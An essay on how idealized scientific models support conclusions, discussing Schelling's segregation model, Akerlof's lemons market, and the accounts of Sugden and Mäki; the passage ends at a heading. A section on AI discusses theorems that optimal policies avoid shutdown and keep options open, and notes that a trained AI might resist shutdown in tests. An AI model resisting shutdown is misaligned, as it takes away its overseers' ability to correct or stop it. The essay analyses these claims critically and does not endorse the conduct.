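# Learning from idealized models: credible worlds, isolation and minimal models, and what they license about trained AI systems

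## Learning about real systems from models known to be false

A scientific model is something researchers study to learn about something else, called the target system or target, such as a housing market, an epidemic or the climate. The model may be a set of equations, a computer program, a laboratory animal or a careful description of an imaginary situation. Nearly every model includes assumptions that its makers know to be false of the target. For example, physicists assume surfaces without friction, and economists assume traders who know every price. These deliberately false assumptions are called idealizations.

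Philosophers of science use the term surrogate (or surrogative) reasoning for studying a model in place of its target and then drawing conclusions about the target. El Skaf, Felline and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogative reasoning in the sciences*, credit the term to Chris Swoyer, who introduced it in 1991. Their examples range from medical researchers using mice to learn about human disease to physicists using fluids to learn about black holes. Usually the target is too far away, too small, too complex, too expensive to build or too dangerous to experiment on, so researchers often cannot check their conclusions against it. El Skaf and colleagues think it is still an open question when such inferences are valid. Similarity between model and target does not settle it, because someone still has to decide which properties matter and how much similarity is enough.

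### The puzzle

A valid deduction guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true. If a premise is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the deduction gives no reason to believe it. For example, the premises that all fish are mammals and that all whales are fish validly imply that all whales are mammals. The conclusion is true, but nobody learns anything about whales from the argument. The results of an idealized model also follow from premises that are false of the target system. Yet economists, biologists and physicists claim to learn about the world from such models, and it is hard to believe that they are always mistaken.

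One can repair the deduction by moving the false assumptions into the conclusion, which turns it into a true conditional of the form "if everything were as the model assumes, such and such would happen." The economist Robert Sugden argues in *Credible Worlds* (2000) that a deduction can be no stronger than its premises, so an honest conclusion must include every assumption of the model as a condition, which makes it a theorem rather than a claim about the world.

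Many economists instead prefer instrumentalism, the view that only a theory's predictions matter, however false its assumptions. This is reasonable for a model with a long record of successful predictions. It does not help much when the target system does not exist yet, or when the model makes no definite prediction, which Sugden observes is true of two of the models he most admires.

The deduction lacks a bridging premise, which would state that something in the model also holds in the target. Without such a premise, no conclusion about the target follows. Philosophers disagree about what could serve as a bridging premise and what would justify asserting it.

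### Schelling's checkerboard

The standard example in this dispute is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. Pennies and dimes lie scattered over an 8-by-8 board, with some squares empty. A coin's neighbours are the coins on the squares that touch its own, of which there are at most eight. A coin counts as content if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Discontented coins move, one at a time, to the nearest empty square where they would be content. A move may make other coins discontented, so the process continues until every coin is content. The pennies and dimes end up in sharply separate blocks, although each coin would be content even if the other kind outnumbered its own two to one among its neighbours.

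These are the rules in Schelling's 1978 book, as Sugden reports them. According to Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, the book's chapter shortens an earlier article. Hegselmann's history also shows that the social scientist James Sakoda had devised a more general checkerboard model by 1949. In the earlier article, *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), Schelling worked by hand on a board of 13 by 16 squares with 138 counters. He began with a random arrangement, in which about half of the average counter's neighbours were of its own kind, and set the demand at one half. In one run the share of like neighbours rose to roughly four-fifths for one kind and five-sixths for the other. The share of counters with no unlike neighbour rose from about 10% to about 40%.

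With a demand of about one-third, however, Schelling called the resulting segregation "slight", with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one, against four or more when the demand was a half. Rounding explains part of the discrepancy with the standard telling. In his illustration of the one-third case, a counter with eight neighbours was content with two of its own kind, while a strict reading of "at least a third" requires three. Sethi (2017), in *Thomas Schelling, methodological subversive*, describes a version in which each coin needs strictly more than a third. It starts from a perfectly mixed board of 60 coins, all content. The experimenter removes 20 at random, puts five back at random, and then lets the discontented coins move. Each time Schelling repeated this, the outcome was highly segregated. Schelling also found that segregation climbs steeply as the demand goes from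 about 35% to 50%, so the rounding rule can matter a good deal in that range. Sugden's remark that segregated neighbourhoods evolve at any demand above zero seems too strong given these counts, at least if "segregated" means sharply segregated.

Schelling moved counters about and Sugden ran a computer program, and both generalized without proof from the boards they had tried. Mathematicians later proved results for particular versions of the model. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) contains one such proof and also recounts an earlier theorem about individuals arranged in a ring, each of whom looks at neighbours up to a distance w. When the share of like neighbours they demand drops from 0.5 to 0.49, the typical size of a segregated stretch jumps from linear in w to exponential in w. Slightly more tolerant individuals end up in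 far larger blocks, which hardly anyone would have guessed from moving counters. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (2018) cites a proof that the average single-colour neighbourhood is also exponential in w on a two-dimensional grid whose edges join up, when the demand is a little below one half.

The theorems are about rings and grids, and the many trials were run on boards, but the conclusion we want is about cities. Sugden's version is roughly that, in any multi-ethnic city, strongly segregated neighbourhoods will evolve if people prefer not to live where the vast majority of their neighbours belong to another group. Real cities have rents, rivers, schools, estate agents and a history of discriminatory law, none of which the theorems cover, and their residents don't move to the nearest vacant square.

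### Optimal policies and trained policies

The same gap opens in research on artificial intelligence. Here the model is often a formal environment called a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for a given present state and action. How the agent reached the present state makes no difference. A reward function attaches a number to each state, or to each action in a state. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps from now counts for γ^t times its size. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a policy π from a state s is the total discounted reward that an agent following π can expect from there:

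V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure from any state.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it collects a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. If it turns right, it collects nothing until a reward of 2 three steps later. With a discount factor of γ, turning right is worth 2γ³, which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.79. The optimal policy therefore turns right when γ = 0.9 (1.46 against 1) and left when γ = 0.5 (0.25 against 1). This calculation compares the available policies to find the best one, but it leaves out how a robot might come to have one policy rather than another.

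A trained policy is the behaviour that a learning algorithm produces from finite training, and it may not be optimal. The algorithm typically doesn't have the transition probabilities and has to learn from a limited number of trial runs. A robot that happens to turn left in its first runs, and collects the reward of 1, may seldom go far enough along the other path to find the reward of 2. Engineers commonly represent the policy by a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. The algorithm changes these weights in small steps that appear to raise the reward, until the improvement levels off or the training budget runs out, and it may stop well short of the best policy. An optimal policy is by definition best from every state, but a realistic environment has far more states than any training run visits, so the network's behaviour in new states depends on how it generalizes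 from the old ones.

Some theorems show, roughly, that in certain MDPs the optimal policies for most reward functions keep options open and avoid shutdown. The question is what we can conclude from them about trained systems. Optimality is the idealization here, as the square grid is in Schelling's model of segregation. It may be a less harmless one, because few people suspect that the segregation depends on the grid being square, but there is a serious possibility that the behaviour in the theorems depends on the policies being optimal.

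### Three strengths of conclusion

People who argue about what a model shows are often arguing about different conclusions. The weakest is that something is possible. Schelling's coins separate sharply without deliberate policy or strong prejudice, though one might have thought that sharp segregation required one or the other. In a passage that Sugden quotes, Schelling himself claims little more than that "certain mechanisms could work". This could mean that the process is logically consistent, which one board is enough to show, or that it could occur among real people, which requires some premise about what they are like. Likewise, an MDP can show that an optimal policy may avoid shutdown even though the reward function has no term for survival, but this doesn't establish that a system engineers could actually train may do the same.

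A stronger conclusion is that a mechanism is at work in a particular system, for example that mild preferences are helping to keep Detroit segregated. That conclusion requires evidence from Detroit. Schelling's 1971 article names two other processes, organized discrimination and the economic sorting of rich from poor. It leaves open which of them accounts for more of the segregation by colour, and allows that its own topic might rank third in importance. The web page *The Schelling Model* (2012) is much harsher. It calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America arose. These two judgments are consistent, because a model can show a possible cause of segregation that was not the actual cause.

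A pattern on its own also doesn't show which mechanism produced it, because different mechanisms can produce similar patterns. In another of Schelling's experiments, each counter needed three neighbours of its own kind in the eight surrounding squares, and the number of unlike neighbours didn't matter. Just over 75% of neighbours ended up alike, and 38% of counters had no unlike neighbour. These results were close to those he got when half of a counter's neighbours had to be of its own kind, though the two rules represent different motives. Similarly, an AI system might resist shutdown in a test because keeping its options open serves a goal it has acquired, or because it is imitating stories about machines that resist shutdown.

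The strongest of the three conclusions is that a behaviour is likely. This requires counting cases, and the cases counted in the model may not be the relevant ones. Schelling warned that his quantitative measures refer "exclusively to an artificial checkerboard", though he thought that comparisons between them, such as the effect of shrinking a minority, might carry over to some extent. The danger is greater with the theorems about optimal policies, because they use the word "most", which sounds like a probability but refers to reward functions. A forecast about AI systems needs a count of the systems that training would produce, and training does not pick reward functions at random.

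There are three competing accounts of how a model known to be false can teach us about a real system. For Sugden, a model describes a credible world, an imagined world that could be real given what we believe about how the world works. We reason from it to real cities by induction, much as we reason from Baltimore to Cleveland. The philosopher Uskali Mäki holds that false assumptions isolate one factor or mechanism from everything that would disturb it, so the model can be true of that mechanism while false of nearly everything else. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that we can learn even from a minimal model, which doesn't resemble its target, follow accepted laws, or isolate a real factor. Such a model can refute an impossibility hypothesis, a claim that something cannot happen or cannot happen without a stated condition. Grüne-Yanoff's account is the most modest, since it aims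 only at conclusions about possibility. Sugden also wants Schelling's model to give us some reason to believe that preferences are a cause of segregation in actual cities.

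## Models as credible worlds: Sugden's account

Sugden argues for that stronger conclusion from two models, Schelling's checkerboard and the market for "lemons", American slang for cars that turn out to be bad. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) introduced the second model and founded the study of asymmetric information, in which one side of a deal knows more than the other. Sugden, who builds such models himself, chose these two because almost every economist admires Akerlof's and he particularly admires Schelling's. Both are abstract and unrealistic, and he wanted to find out what we can learn about the world from them, and how.

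### The market for lemons

Akerlof starts from the large difference in price between a new car and one that has just left the showroom. He suggests that the difference arises because the owner of a nearly new car knows whether it is a bad one and the buyer doesn't. Economists used to attribute it informally to the joy of owning something new. Akerlof then describes an imaginary market.

The cars in this market differ only in quality, which Akerlof measures in money. A car of quality x is worth x to its present owner and 3x/2 to a potential buyer, so every car ought to change hands. Each owner knows the quality of his own car, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer. All traders are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff. Suppose that qualities are spread evenly from zero to $2,000 and that buyers have plenty of money.

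At a price of $1,000, only the owners of cars worth up to $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000 for it. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw. The average falls to $375, which makes a car worth about $560 to a buyer, and again nobody buys. In general, at any price p up to $2,000 the average quality is p/2, and a buyer values the average car at

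(3/2) × (p/2) = 3p/4

which is always less than p. Above $2,000 every owner would sell, but the average car is still worth only $1,500 to a buyer. Nothing trades at any price, although each car is worth half as much again to buyers as to its owner.

Now suppose that the owners, like the buyers, know only how quality is distributed across the cars. An owner values his car at the average of $1,000 and a buyer values it at $1,500, so any price in between suits them both. This change in what the owners know is enough by itself to bring trade back.

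People do sell nearly new cars, so the result is too strong for the fact that Akerlof set out to explain. Sugden takes the model to describe, in extreme form, a tendency for bad cars to drive out good ones, which in real markets would lower the average quality of used cars and hence their price. Akerlof gives no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know much more than buyers. *The Market for "Lemons"* treats cars as a "finger exercise" and moves on to insurance, the employment of minorities, the costs of dishonesty, and credit in poor countries, where Akerlof thinks the same thing happens. When a market works well despite asymmetric information, he points to guarantees, brand names or professional licences that counteract the problem, so cases that don't fit the model also count as support for it. Sugden admits that this has all the marks of pseudo-science to a follower of Karl Popper,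 who held that a scientific theory must risk refutation.

### Why conceptual exploration is not the whole story

One response is to deny that the models are about the world. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term "conceptual exploration" for studying a model's internal properties without considering how the model relates to reality. On this reading, Akerlof showed economists that their standard results about markets depend on an assumption about who knows what, and the used cars are only a story to help the reader. Schelling's coins were likewise only a counterexample to a common view about segregation. When Sugden presented his paper, he was surprised by how many economists preferred this reading of the two models.

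He rejects it because both authors write so much about the real world. Schelling, for example, describes the cafeteria of a baseball training camp, where a player may happily join a mixed table but feels self-conscious about being the seventh at a table with six players of the other colour. A counterexample would not need this material, so Schelling must have included it to persuade us that real people have such preferences. Sugden compares the models to concept cars because the modellers are confident that a working explanation can follow the sketch, which takes more than confidence in the model's logical consistency.

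This is convincing about what Schelling and Akerlof wanted, but it doesn't settle what they were entitled to claim, since an author can hope to explain something and establish only that the explanation is possible. In *Credible Worlds, Capacities and Mechanisms* (2009), Sugden also regretted having called their strategies clearly realist, that is, aimed at real causes. He allowed that many modellers see their own work as conceptual exploration, but still thought that his account captured a significant part of scientific practice.

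Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, accepts conceptual exploration in pure theory. His example is a 1987 model by the game theorist Robert Aumann. Game theorists often assume that all players are rational, that all of them know this, that all know that all know it, and so on. Nobody was sure that this assumption was coherent, and Aumann found a consistent mathematical form for it. He was not trying to explain observed behaviour, so he did not need to provide evidence. But Sugden calls it bad faith when an economist offers a model as an explanation of some observed behaviour and then, before an audience that knows the evidence, says the model was only an exercise in testing the theory.

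### The gap between the result and the claim

Sugden describes in general terms what is missing if the models are meant to explain something. Let x be the thing we want to explain, v₁ the factor we are interested in, and v₂, …, vₙ everything else that might affect x. A model establishes how x depends on v₁ when the other variables have the values v₂*, …, vₙ* that the modeller gave them. Readers take away a claim about how x depends on v₁ when the other variables are held fixed at any values. In Akerlof's case, x is the volume of trade and v₁ is the asymmetry of information. The general claim, as Sugden tentatively words it, is that in all markets more asymmetry means less trade, other things being equal.

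A small change to the example shows how wide the gap can be. If the worst car is worth $1,000 rather than nothing, so that qualities run evenly from $1,000 to $2,000, and everything else stays the same, then every owner is willing to sell at a price of $2,100. The average car is worth $1,500 to its owner and $2,250 to a buyer, so buyers are willing too. Every car changes hands even though buyers still cannot tell a good one from a bad one, so asymmetric information does not reduce trade at all in this market. The general claim can still hold as a statement about what tends to happen, but Akerlof's calculation does not show how strong the tendency is or how often it occurs.

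### Three arguments from the model to the world

Sugden thinks that only induction can close the gap. By induction he means any reasoning that goes from particular statements to more general ones. He uses R for a regularity, such as sharp segregation, and F for the factors that might cause it, such as a common wish not to be heavily outnumbered. He then finds three arguments that Akerlof and Schelling could be making:

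| Argument | Premise about the model | Premises about the real world | Conclusion about the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | F causes R | F operates; R occurs | F causes R |
| Prediction | F causes R | F operates | R occurs |
| Abduction | F causes R | R occurs | F operates |

In each case the premises give "reason to believe" the conclusion but do not entail it. The inductive step is always from F causing R in the model to F causing R more generally, but it carries a different risk in each argument.

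In the explanation argument, we observe a segregated city whose residents have mild preferences and conclude that the preferences caused the segregation. Both premises could be true of a city where discriminatory law caused all of the segregation. The prediction argument requires that nothing in the real surroundings stops F from having its effect, and Akerlof's guarantees and brand names are examples of things that do. It is the only one of the three arguments that we can use before anyone has observed R. In abduction, we reason from an effect back to its cause, as when someone looks at a segregated city and concludes that its residents must have mild preferences. A general link from F to R is not really enough for this, because other causes of R may also be common.

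Sugden later made the conclusions more modest. In *How fictional accounts can explain* (2012), he says he should have written "some reason to believe". That claim is much easier to defend, because we can have some reason to believe a thing while having much better reasons to doubt it.

Sometimes a modeller starts without an observation to explain. In *Explanations in search of observations*, Sugden (2011) describes economists and biologists who invent a credible world with a regularity in it, then suggest that a similar regularity may exist somewhere and that, if it does, their model would explain it. They usually give little guidance about where to look. For example, John Maynard Smith, who brought game theory to the study of animal fights, had models in which seemingly paradoxical patterns of behaviour were stable. Sugden reports that Maynard Smith later learned of a few apparent examples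 in nature, and took their rarity to support the view that such patterns are possible but unlikely.

### Why separability and robustness do not close the gap

The inductive step would be easy if causes always added up, because a relation that holds at the model's fixed values would then hold at all values. John Stuart Mill thought that social causes do add up, much as forces do in mechanics, with each contributing the same amount whatever else is going on. He argued that people in society have no properties except those that come from the nature of individuals. Sugden replies that this reduces social facts to facts about individuals but doesn't show that causes add. A rise in price may reduce consumption in some circumstances and not in others, even though consumption is only what individuals consume. In the car market, the same asymmetry of information stops all trade in one version and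 none in the other.

Hausman defends the assumption on the grounds that economic models which rely on it have been successful. Sugden answers that this success, if we grant it, may be due to economists' good judgment about when to rely on a model. They may have used models mainly where they had independent reasons to expect causes to add up, in which case the models' success doesn't support the assumption in general.

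Another candidate is robustness, which means that a result survives changes in the assumptions behind it. Sugden thinks theorists learn which assumptions a result depends on by testing for robustness. He sees no reason why the main results would change if Akerlof's traders disliked risk or Schelling's board were made of triangles or hexagons, though he relies on intuition about how the models work.

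Sugden considers all of this useful, but thinks it supports conclusions only about models. Other philosophers have since argued that robustness provides stronger support than he allows.

### What makes a world credible

Sugden suggests that we can be more confident in the inductive step the better we can understand the model as a description of how the world could be. Induction usually takes us from some members of a category to others, for example from Baltimore to Cleveland, which are both large industrial cities in the same part of the country. Schelling's checkerboard cities also belong to a category, possible cities, which includes real ones. Counting a checkerboard city as a member means accepting that it could be real.

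Sugden argues that modelers construct credible worlds rather than derive them by removing complications from real ones. He asks what one would have to seal off to turn Norwich, where he works, into Schelling's checkerboard city, and can't think of anything. Schelling's city is simpler than Norwich, but it isn't a simplified version of it. Mäki disagrees and holds that credible worlds are still isolations.

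Sugden compares credibility in models with credibility in realistic novels. We accept that the people in a novel never lived, but we object if one of them acts out of character, or if a historical novel includes something that people of the time could not have had. As a teenager, Sugden read Stan Barstow's *A Kind of Loving*, in which an ordinary young man gets his girlfriend pregnant and ends up in a marriage he doesn't want. The novel gave him a vivid sense of what might follow from things he could imagine himself doing. It was presumably a good guide partly because Barstow knew how people around him would react to such a situation, whereas a novelist who was guessing might have written an equally vivid but much less useful book.

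Sugden says he cannot fully explain what makes an economic model credible, but he offers two tests from his own practice. One is that the assumptions should fit together, and not only in the sense of being logically consistent. An economist may reasonably assume either well-informed, highly rational agents or poorly informed agents who follow rules of thumb. But a model in which the same agents are hyper-rational in one context and crude in another is flawed in the same way as a novel whose hero acts out of character. It also raises the suspicion that the modeller chose the assumptions to get a particular result.

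The other test is whether the assumptions agree with what we know about causes in the real world. Akerlof assumes that prices move to the level at which supply matches demand, and economists have seen this happen in many natural and laboratory markets. Psychological and sociological evidence and ordinary experience support Schelling's assumption that many people have at least mild preferences about their neighbours. In Sugden's view, details such as the exact figure of 3/2 in Akerlof's model don't need this kind of support. Similarly, a novelist who needs a middle-aged Englishman may call him Frank, make him 48 and have him live in Ipswich, though the name should be believable.

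Such details are not so easy to identify. Raising the value of the worst car from zero to $1,000 brings all the trade back, even though setting it at zero also looks like a harmless choice. A market without worthless cars is at least as credible as Akerlof's by both of Sugden's tests, but it leads to the opposite result. We have to do the calculation to find out which details matter, because we can't judge this from a sense that the model world could be real.

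### Which similarities matter

Any induction relies on a judgment that two things are similar in the relevant ways, and Sugden does not say which similarities between a model and the world are relevant. He asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like the checkerboard's. It may not be, but we can argue from Baltimore to Cleveland without knowing what causes segregation in either, because whatever is at work in one is probably at work in the other. The checkerboard has only the causes that Schelling put there. If discriminatory law caused segregation in both cities, we would still predict Cleveland correctly by arguing from Baltimore, but arguing from the checkerboard would give us the wrong explanation.

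Sugden responded to this kind of objection in his reply to the philosopher Julian Reiss. Reiss had described a paradox of three claims: economic models are false, they explain, and only true accounts can explain. Sugden rejects the third claim. Reiss had taken him to mean that credibility makes a model explanatory, but Sugden answers that credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation. He treats it as one dimension of similarity, and similarity is his basic idea, as it was for the philosopher Ronald Giere. We infer similar causes from similar effects, and Sugden thinks that asking for anything more is asking "one question too many".

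Sugden gives some reason why a match between model and world should matter. Economists accept only certain kinds of model, and it is hard to build a simple one within those limits that reproduces a real pattern. Success is therefore surprising, and the surprise is some evidence that the model gets something right about the world.

A model's match with the facts is stronger evidence the harder it was to achieve. Sugden's 2023 paper describes theorists who take a fact about behaviour that seems to conflict with standard theory and search for auxiliary assumptions, however unrealistic, that will reconcile the two. One such model explains people's envy of richer neighbours by assuming that parents want their children to win desirable spouses in a contest that favours the wealthy. If a skilled economist can do this for almost any fact, a match is mostly evidence of the economist's skill. Schelling's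 match is better evidence because he used a few simple rules and wasn't defending a theory. But he also got much the same pattern from a rule that expresses a different motive, so even his match does not single out one cause. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright is more critical of economic models in general because their results depend on their unrealistic assumptions. In *If No Capacities then No Credible Worlds* (2009), she writes that drawing conclusions from them about a real situation "seems a bad bet".

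### Two meanings of "credible"

Grüne-Yanoff noticed that Sugden uses "credible" in two ways. Sugden calls Schelling's imaginary cities credible, and he also says it is "at least credible" that the causes at work in them are at work in real cities. In his official sense, a credible city is one that could exist, even though we know it does not, whereas a credible claim about real cities is normally one that is likely to be true. A world can be credible without making any claim about our own world likely. For example, a city with no history of discriminatory law could easily exist, but that is no reason to think such law was unimportant in Detroit.

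Sugden conceded the point to Grüne-Yanoff and suggested that "reasonable" or "defensible" would be better words for the inference. The correction is small, but the ambiguity had made the argument look stronger than it was. Once the ambiguity is removed, a reader can accept that the checkerboard city could exist without accepting any claim about Detroit.

Sugden now explains credibility as truthlikeness, the quality that makes a novel realistic although it is fiction. He still reads Schelling as claiming to explain real segregation. But he adds that if Schelling offered only a potential explanation, as some think, "potential" must have some empirical content. Schelling would then be saying that his explanation may well be the true one and that it deserves further research. This useful position is stronger than mere consistency but weaker than a claim about actual causes, and it is probably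 easier to defend than Sugden's argument of 2000. It would justify studying the housing market in Detroit, for example, while leaving open what the study would find.

### Dependence on background belief

People also disagree about which worlds are credible. Sugden imagines two economists looking at a model in which rational choice produces a pattern that also occurs in real life. One believes that most people choose more or less rationally most of the time, while the other believes that their decisions often follow the biases that psychologists study. The first will find the model closer to reality and be more impressed by it. Reiss regards this disagreement as fatal to Sugden's account, because upbringing and theoretical taste have nothing to do with whether a model explains anything.

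Sugden accepts the dependence. He thinks that explanatoriness is ultimately a psychological notion and that philosophers have no outside rule for certifying good explanations. In his view, a group of researchers gains authority by finding regularities that are unexpected but predictable. This is a fair answer for a field with such a record. But a new field, or one whose predictions nobody has been able to check, has no such record, and its members may simply share the same assumptions. The reasoning also risks being circular. If someone who believes in rational choice finds a model persuasive because its agents are rational, the model can do little to support that belief.

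### Is a credible world a possible one?

Many philosophers who reject Sugden's step from model to actual cause still accept the weaker claim that a credible model shows its result to be possible. In *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, Sjölin Wirling (2021) challenges this claim. She is concerned with toy models that are not supported by a well-confirmed theory, which include Schelling's and Akerlof's. Without that support, the models' credibility has to serve as the evidence that their results could really occur.

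Some philosophers hold that being able to imagine a situation gives us reason to think it possible. But we seem able to imagine silver with an atomic number other than 47, which is impossible. Imagination therefore needs constraints before we can rely on it, and Sjölin Wirling argues that credibility does too. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, on the word of others who can see the future. The story is coherent, although the backward causation it needs may be impossible. She also mentions an early science-fiction story in which a huge generator disturbs the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. A reader who did not know that physicists had abandoned the ether would have found nothing wrong with the story. If models are credible in the way novels are, a credible model may describe something impossible.

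A defender of credibility could say that models are credible in some other sense, one that does track possibility. But this gives up the comparison with novels, which was the main reason to think that we can recognize credibility when we see it. The defender could instead say that a judgment of credibility counts only if it draws on the right background knowledge. Sjölin Wirling then asks what this knowledge is and how anyone acquires it. It cannot be an accepted theory of segregation, because the model was supposed to help us where we have no such theory.

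Knowing the laws of nature isn't enough either, at least in Schelling's case. The view he opposed was about what can happen in human societies, and nobody ever thought that physics prevents mildly prejudiced people from ending up in segregated neighbourhoods. Showing that something is possible in a wide sense doesn't refute the claim that it is impossible in a narrower one. For example, the fact that the laws of nature might have been different is no objection to physicists who say that nothing with mass can travel faster than light. The social sciences have few laws that could define the narrower sense, so the defender also has to say which kind of possibility they mean.

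Sugden's second test relies on background knowledge, since it requires a model's assumptions to agree with known causes. This gives a partial answer for the checkerboard. We know from experience that people may dislike being heavily outnumbered and sometimes move house because of it, and the coins show where this can lead. But then our experience and the working of the model together support the possibility, and the impression of a credible world adds little. The approach will also work less well for things people have hardly any experience of, where they are more like the reader of the ether story, who finds it credible because she doesn't know what rules it out.

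## Models as isolations and surrogate systems: Mäki's account

On Mäki's account, the mechanism the model isolates must also operate in the real city, but the model world as a whole need not be believable. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Mäki's three notions of isolation*, finds the idea of isolating one factor already in Mill and in economists such as Carl Menger and Alfred Marshall, but thinks that few current philosophers of science have explored it as thoroughly as Mäki.

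### False assumptions as laboratory controls

Experimenters shield the thing they are studying from outside influences. Mäki (2009), in *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems*, argues that theorists do the same in thought, by assuming that a disturbing factor is absent, constant or in some normal state. An astronomer studying gravity between the sun and one planet assumes that the other planets and moons exert no force. An economist studying comparative advantage, the gain countries make by specializing in what they produce relatively cheaply, assumes two countries that each produce one kind of good and trade only with each other. Theorists knowingly make these false assumptions to exclude outside influences from the system.

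A theorist can do this by idealization, which sets a quantity to an extreme value such as zero or infinity, or by omission, which leaves the quantity out altogether. Lehtinen, in *Uskali Mäki's realist philosophy of economics*, reproduces an example of omission that Mäki gave in 1992. The demand q₁ for a good depends on its own price p₁ and on the prices of the goods that people buy along with it or instead of it:

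q₁ = f(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The economist drops every price except the first and writes q₁ = f(p₁). The shorter equation contains no false number, but it will mislead anyone who uses it to predict sales while a competitor is cutting prices. In Mäki's terms, a successful isolation may give nothing but the truth about the factor it isolates, though no isolation gives the whole truth about a phenomenon.

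Mäki's favourite case, described in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions* (2020), is the isolated state of the nineteenth-century German economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen. Thünen imagined a flat, evenly fertile plain without navigable rivers, cut off from the outside world, with a single town at its centre. Land is more expensive near the town, and transport is more expensive far from it. Perfectly informed farmers balance the two costs, and the different uses of land form concentric rings around the town. Thünen knew that no region looks like this, but he said that his assumptions let him establish the operation of a factor that we "see but dimly" in reality, where other factors always interfere with it.

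To explain the much messier pattern around Beijing, a researcher can add rivers, mountains and other towns back to the model alongside the effect of distance. Alternatively, the researcher can treat Thünen's rings as a benchmark and explain only the deviations from them, using the factors he left out. Both procedures assume that distance still has much the same effect once the other factors return. This is close to Mill's assumption that causes add up, which Sugden thought economists had no general reason to make.

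Mäki also separates an idealization from the claims that people use it to make. An economist who assumes that a country has no exports or imports may mean that its foreign trade is negligible for her purpose, or that her model applies only to economies that are nearly closed. She may also mean only that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable, or that she will drop it in a later version. All of these claims can be true even though the country trades. But Lehtinen points out that the last two have very little to do with the truth of the model. Only a claim about negligibility or applicability gives us a reason to trust the result. For example, assuming a vacuum is harmless for most purposes when a cannonball falls, but not when a feather does.

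Milton Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximize profit by comparing it to physicists' assumption of a vacuum. Mäki thinks this is the wrong comparison. Assuming a vacuum removes air resistance, so its counterpart in economics is the assumption that firms have no motives besides profit. Maximization corresponds to gravity, the factor under study. Optimality in an MDP may also be the factor under study, and if so we can't defend assuming it the way we would defend assuming a vacuum.

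### Removing and adding

Sugden objected that modellers construct their worlds rather than isolating parts of a real place such as Norwich. Many assumptions even seem to add things that no real place contains. Assuming perfect information, for example, seems to give people superhuman minds. On Mäki's reading, that assumption removes from the model the need to search for, acquire and process information. Similarly, the assumption that prices adjust at infinite speed removes the process of adjustment. In the same way, a chemist may have to add a purifier to a substance to remove its impurities.

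This is a good account of why economists often make such assumptions, but the purpose of an assumption does not determine its effects. If the buyers in Akerlof's market had perfect information, a car of quality x could sell at any price between x and 3x/2, so every car would be sold. The assumption removes the search for information, as Mäki says, but it also removes the ignorance that stopped the trade. We can't tell whether perfect information isolates a mechanism or removes it until we know which mechanism we are studying.

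Mäki also replies, more directly, that "isolation" can refer to a process or to its product. Sugden took it to mean a process that starts with a real object and strips away its features, whereas Mäki means the product, a model in which certain factors have no influence, however the modeller arrived at it. Schelling's board has no collective action, no forceful zoning, no big differences in income or price, and no square better than another. It therefore isolates the link between individual preferences and residential patterns, even if Schelling never started from a real city. On this reading, a model can be both a construction and an isolation, so Sugden's point about Norwich is not an objection to Mäki's account.

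### What makes a model a representation

Isolation is half of Mäki's account, which he calls MISS, for "models as isolations and surrogate systems". The other half is a definition of representation with seven components:

| Component | Role | In Schelling's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Uses the model | Schelling, or anyone who takes up his model |
| Object | Stands for the target, so that the agent can examine it instead | An imagined city |
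| Target | The real system the agent wants to learn about | Real cities |
| Purpose | Helps determine which resemblances matter | Showing how segregation could come about |
| Audience | The people the agent addresses | Other social scientists |
| Issues of resemblance | Open questions about whether the object is like the target | Whether the same mechanism works in real housing markets |
| Commentary | Identifies the other components and fits them together | Schelling's remarks about what his model is for |

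The object is the imagined city, which the board and its coins only describe. Residents of the imagined city move themselves, but coins can't decide to move, so Schelling, who isn't part of the model, has to move them.

The definition separates standing for a target from resembling it. The modeller can decide that an object will stand for Detroit, but whether it resembles Detroit depends on what Detroit is like. Mäki does not require a representation to resemble its target, only that genuine issues of resemblance can arise. For that, the resemblance must be something the modeller could achieve, and it must concern features that matter for the purpose. This sensibly allows a model to represent a city badly, but it also means that we learn nothing about a city just from the fact that a model represents it.

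Much therefore depends on the commentary, which modellers often leave incomplete. Schelling wrote that his models at most illustrate "the kind of analysis that is needed", along with some phenomena to expect and questions to ask. Mäki suspects that Schelling was playing down his ambitions to leave critics less to attack. Lehtinen thinks that the notion of commentary still needs work and combines several things that might be better kept separate. He compares it with what Giere and Hausman call a theoretical hypothesis, a true or false statement that a model is similar to a real system. A commentary identifies the similarities that matter, but Mäki doesn't specify whether it can itself be true or false. If it can't, it only shows where a bridging premise is needed and, unlike a theoretical hypothesis, can't serve as that premise.

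Mäki objects that theoretical hypotheses in economics tend to be plainly false. His example is "the Dutch economy is a general equilibrium system", meaning that supply matches demand in all its markets at once. Lehtinen answers that such hypotheses should relate aspects of a model to aspects of an economy, and that better examples might well be true. In *Mäki's MISS*, Hausman calls Mäki's account as a whole "clearly a hit" but "maybe not a home run". According to Lehtinen's summary, Hausman credits it with explaining the enormous diversity of models while giving a specific analysis of what a model is. Hausman prefers to treat models as predicates, which are neither true nor false until someone applies them to something.

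### Surrogates and substitutes

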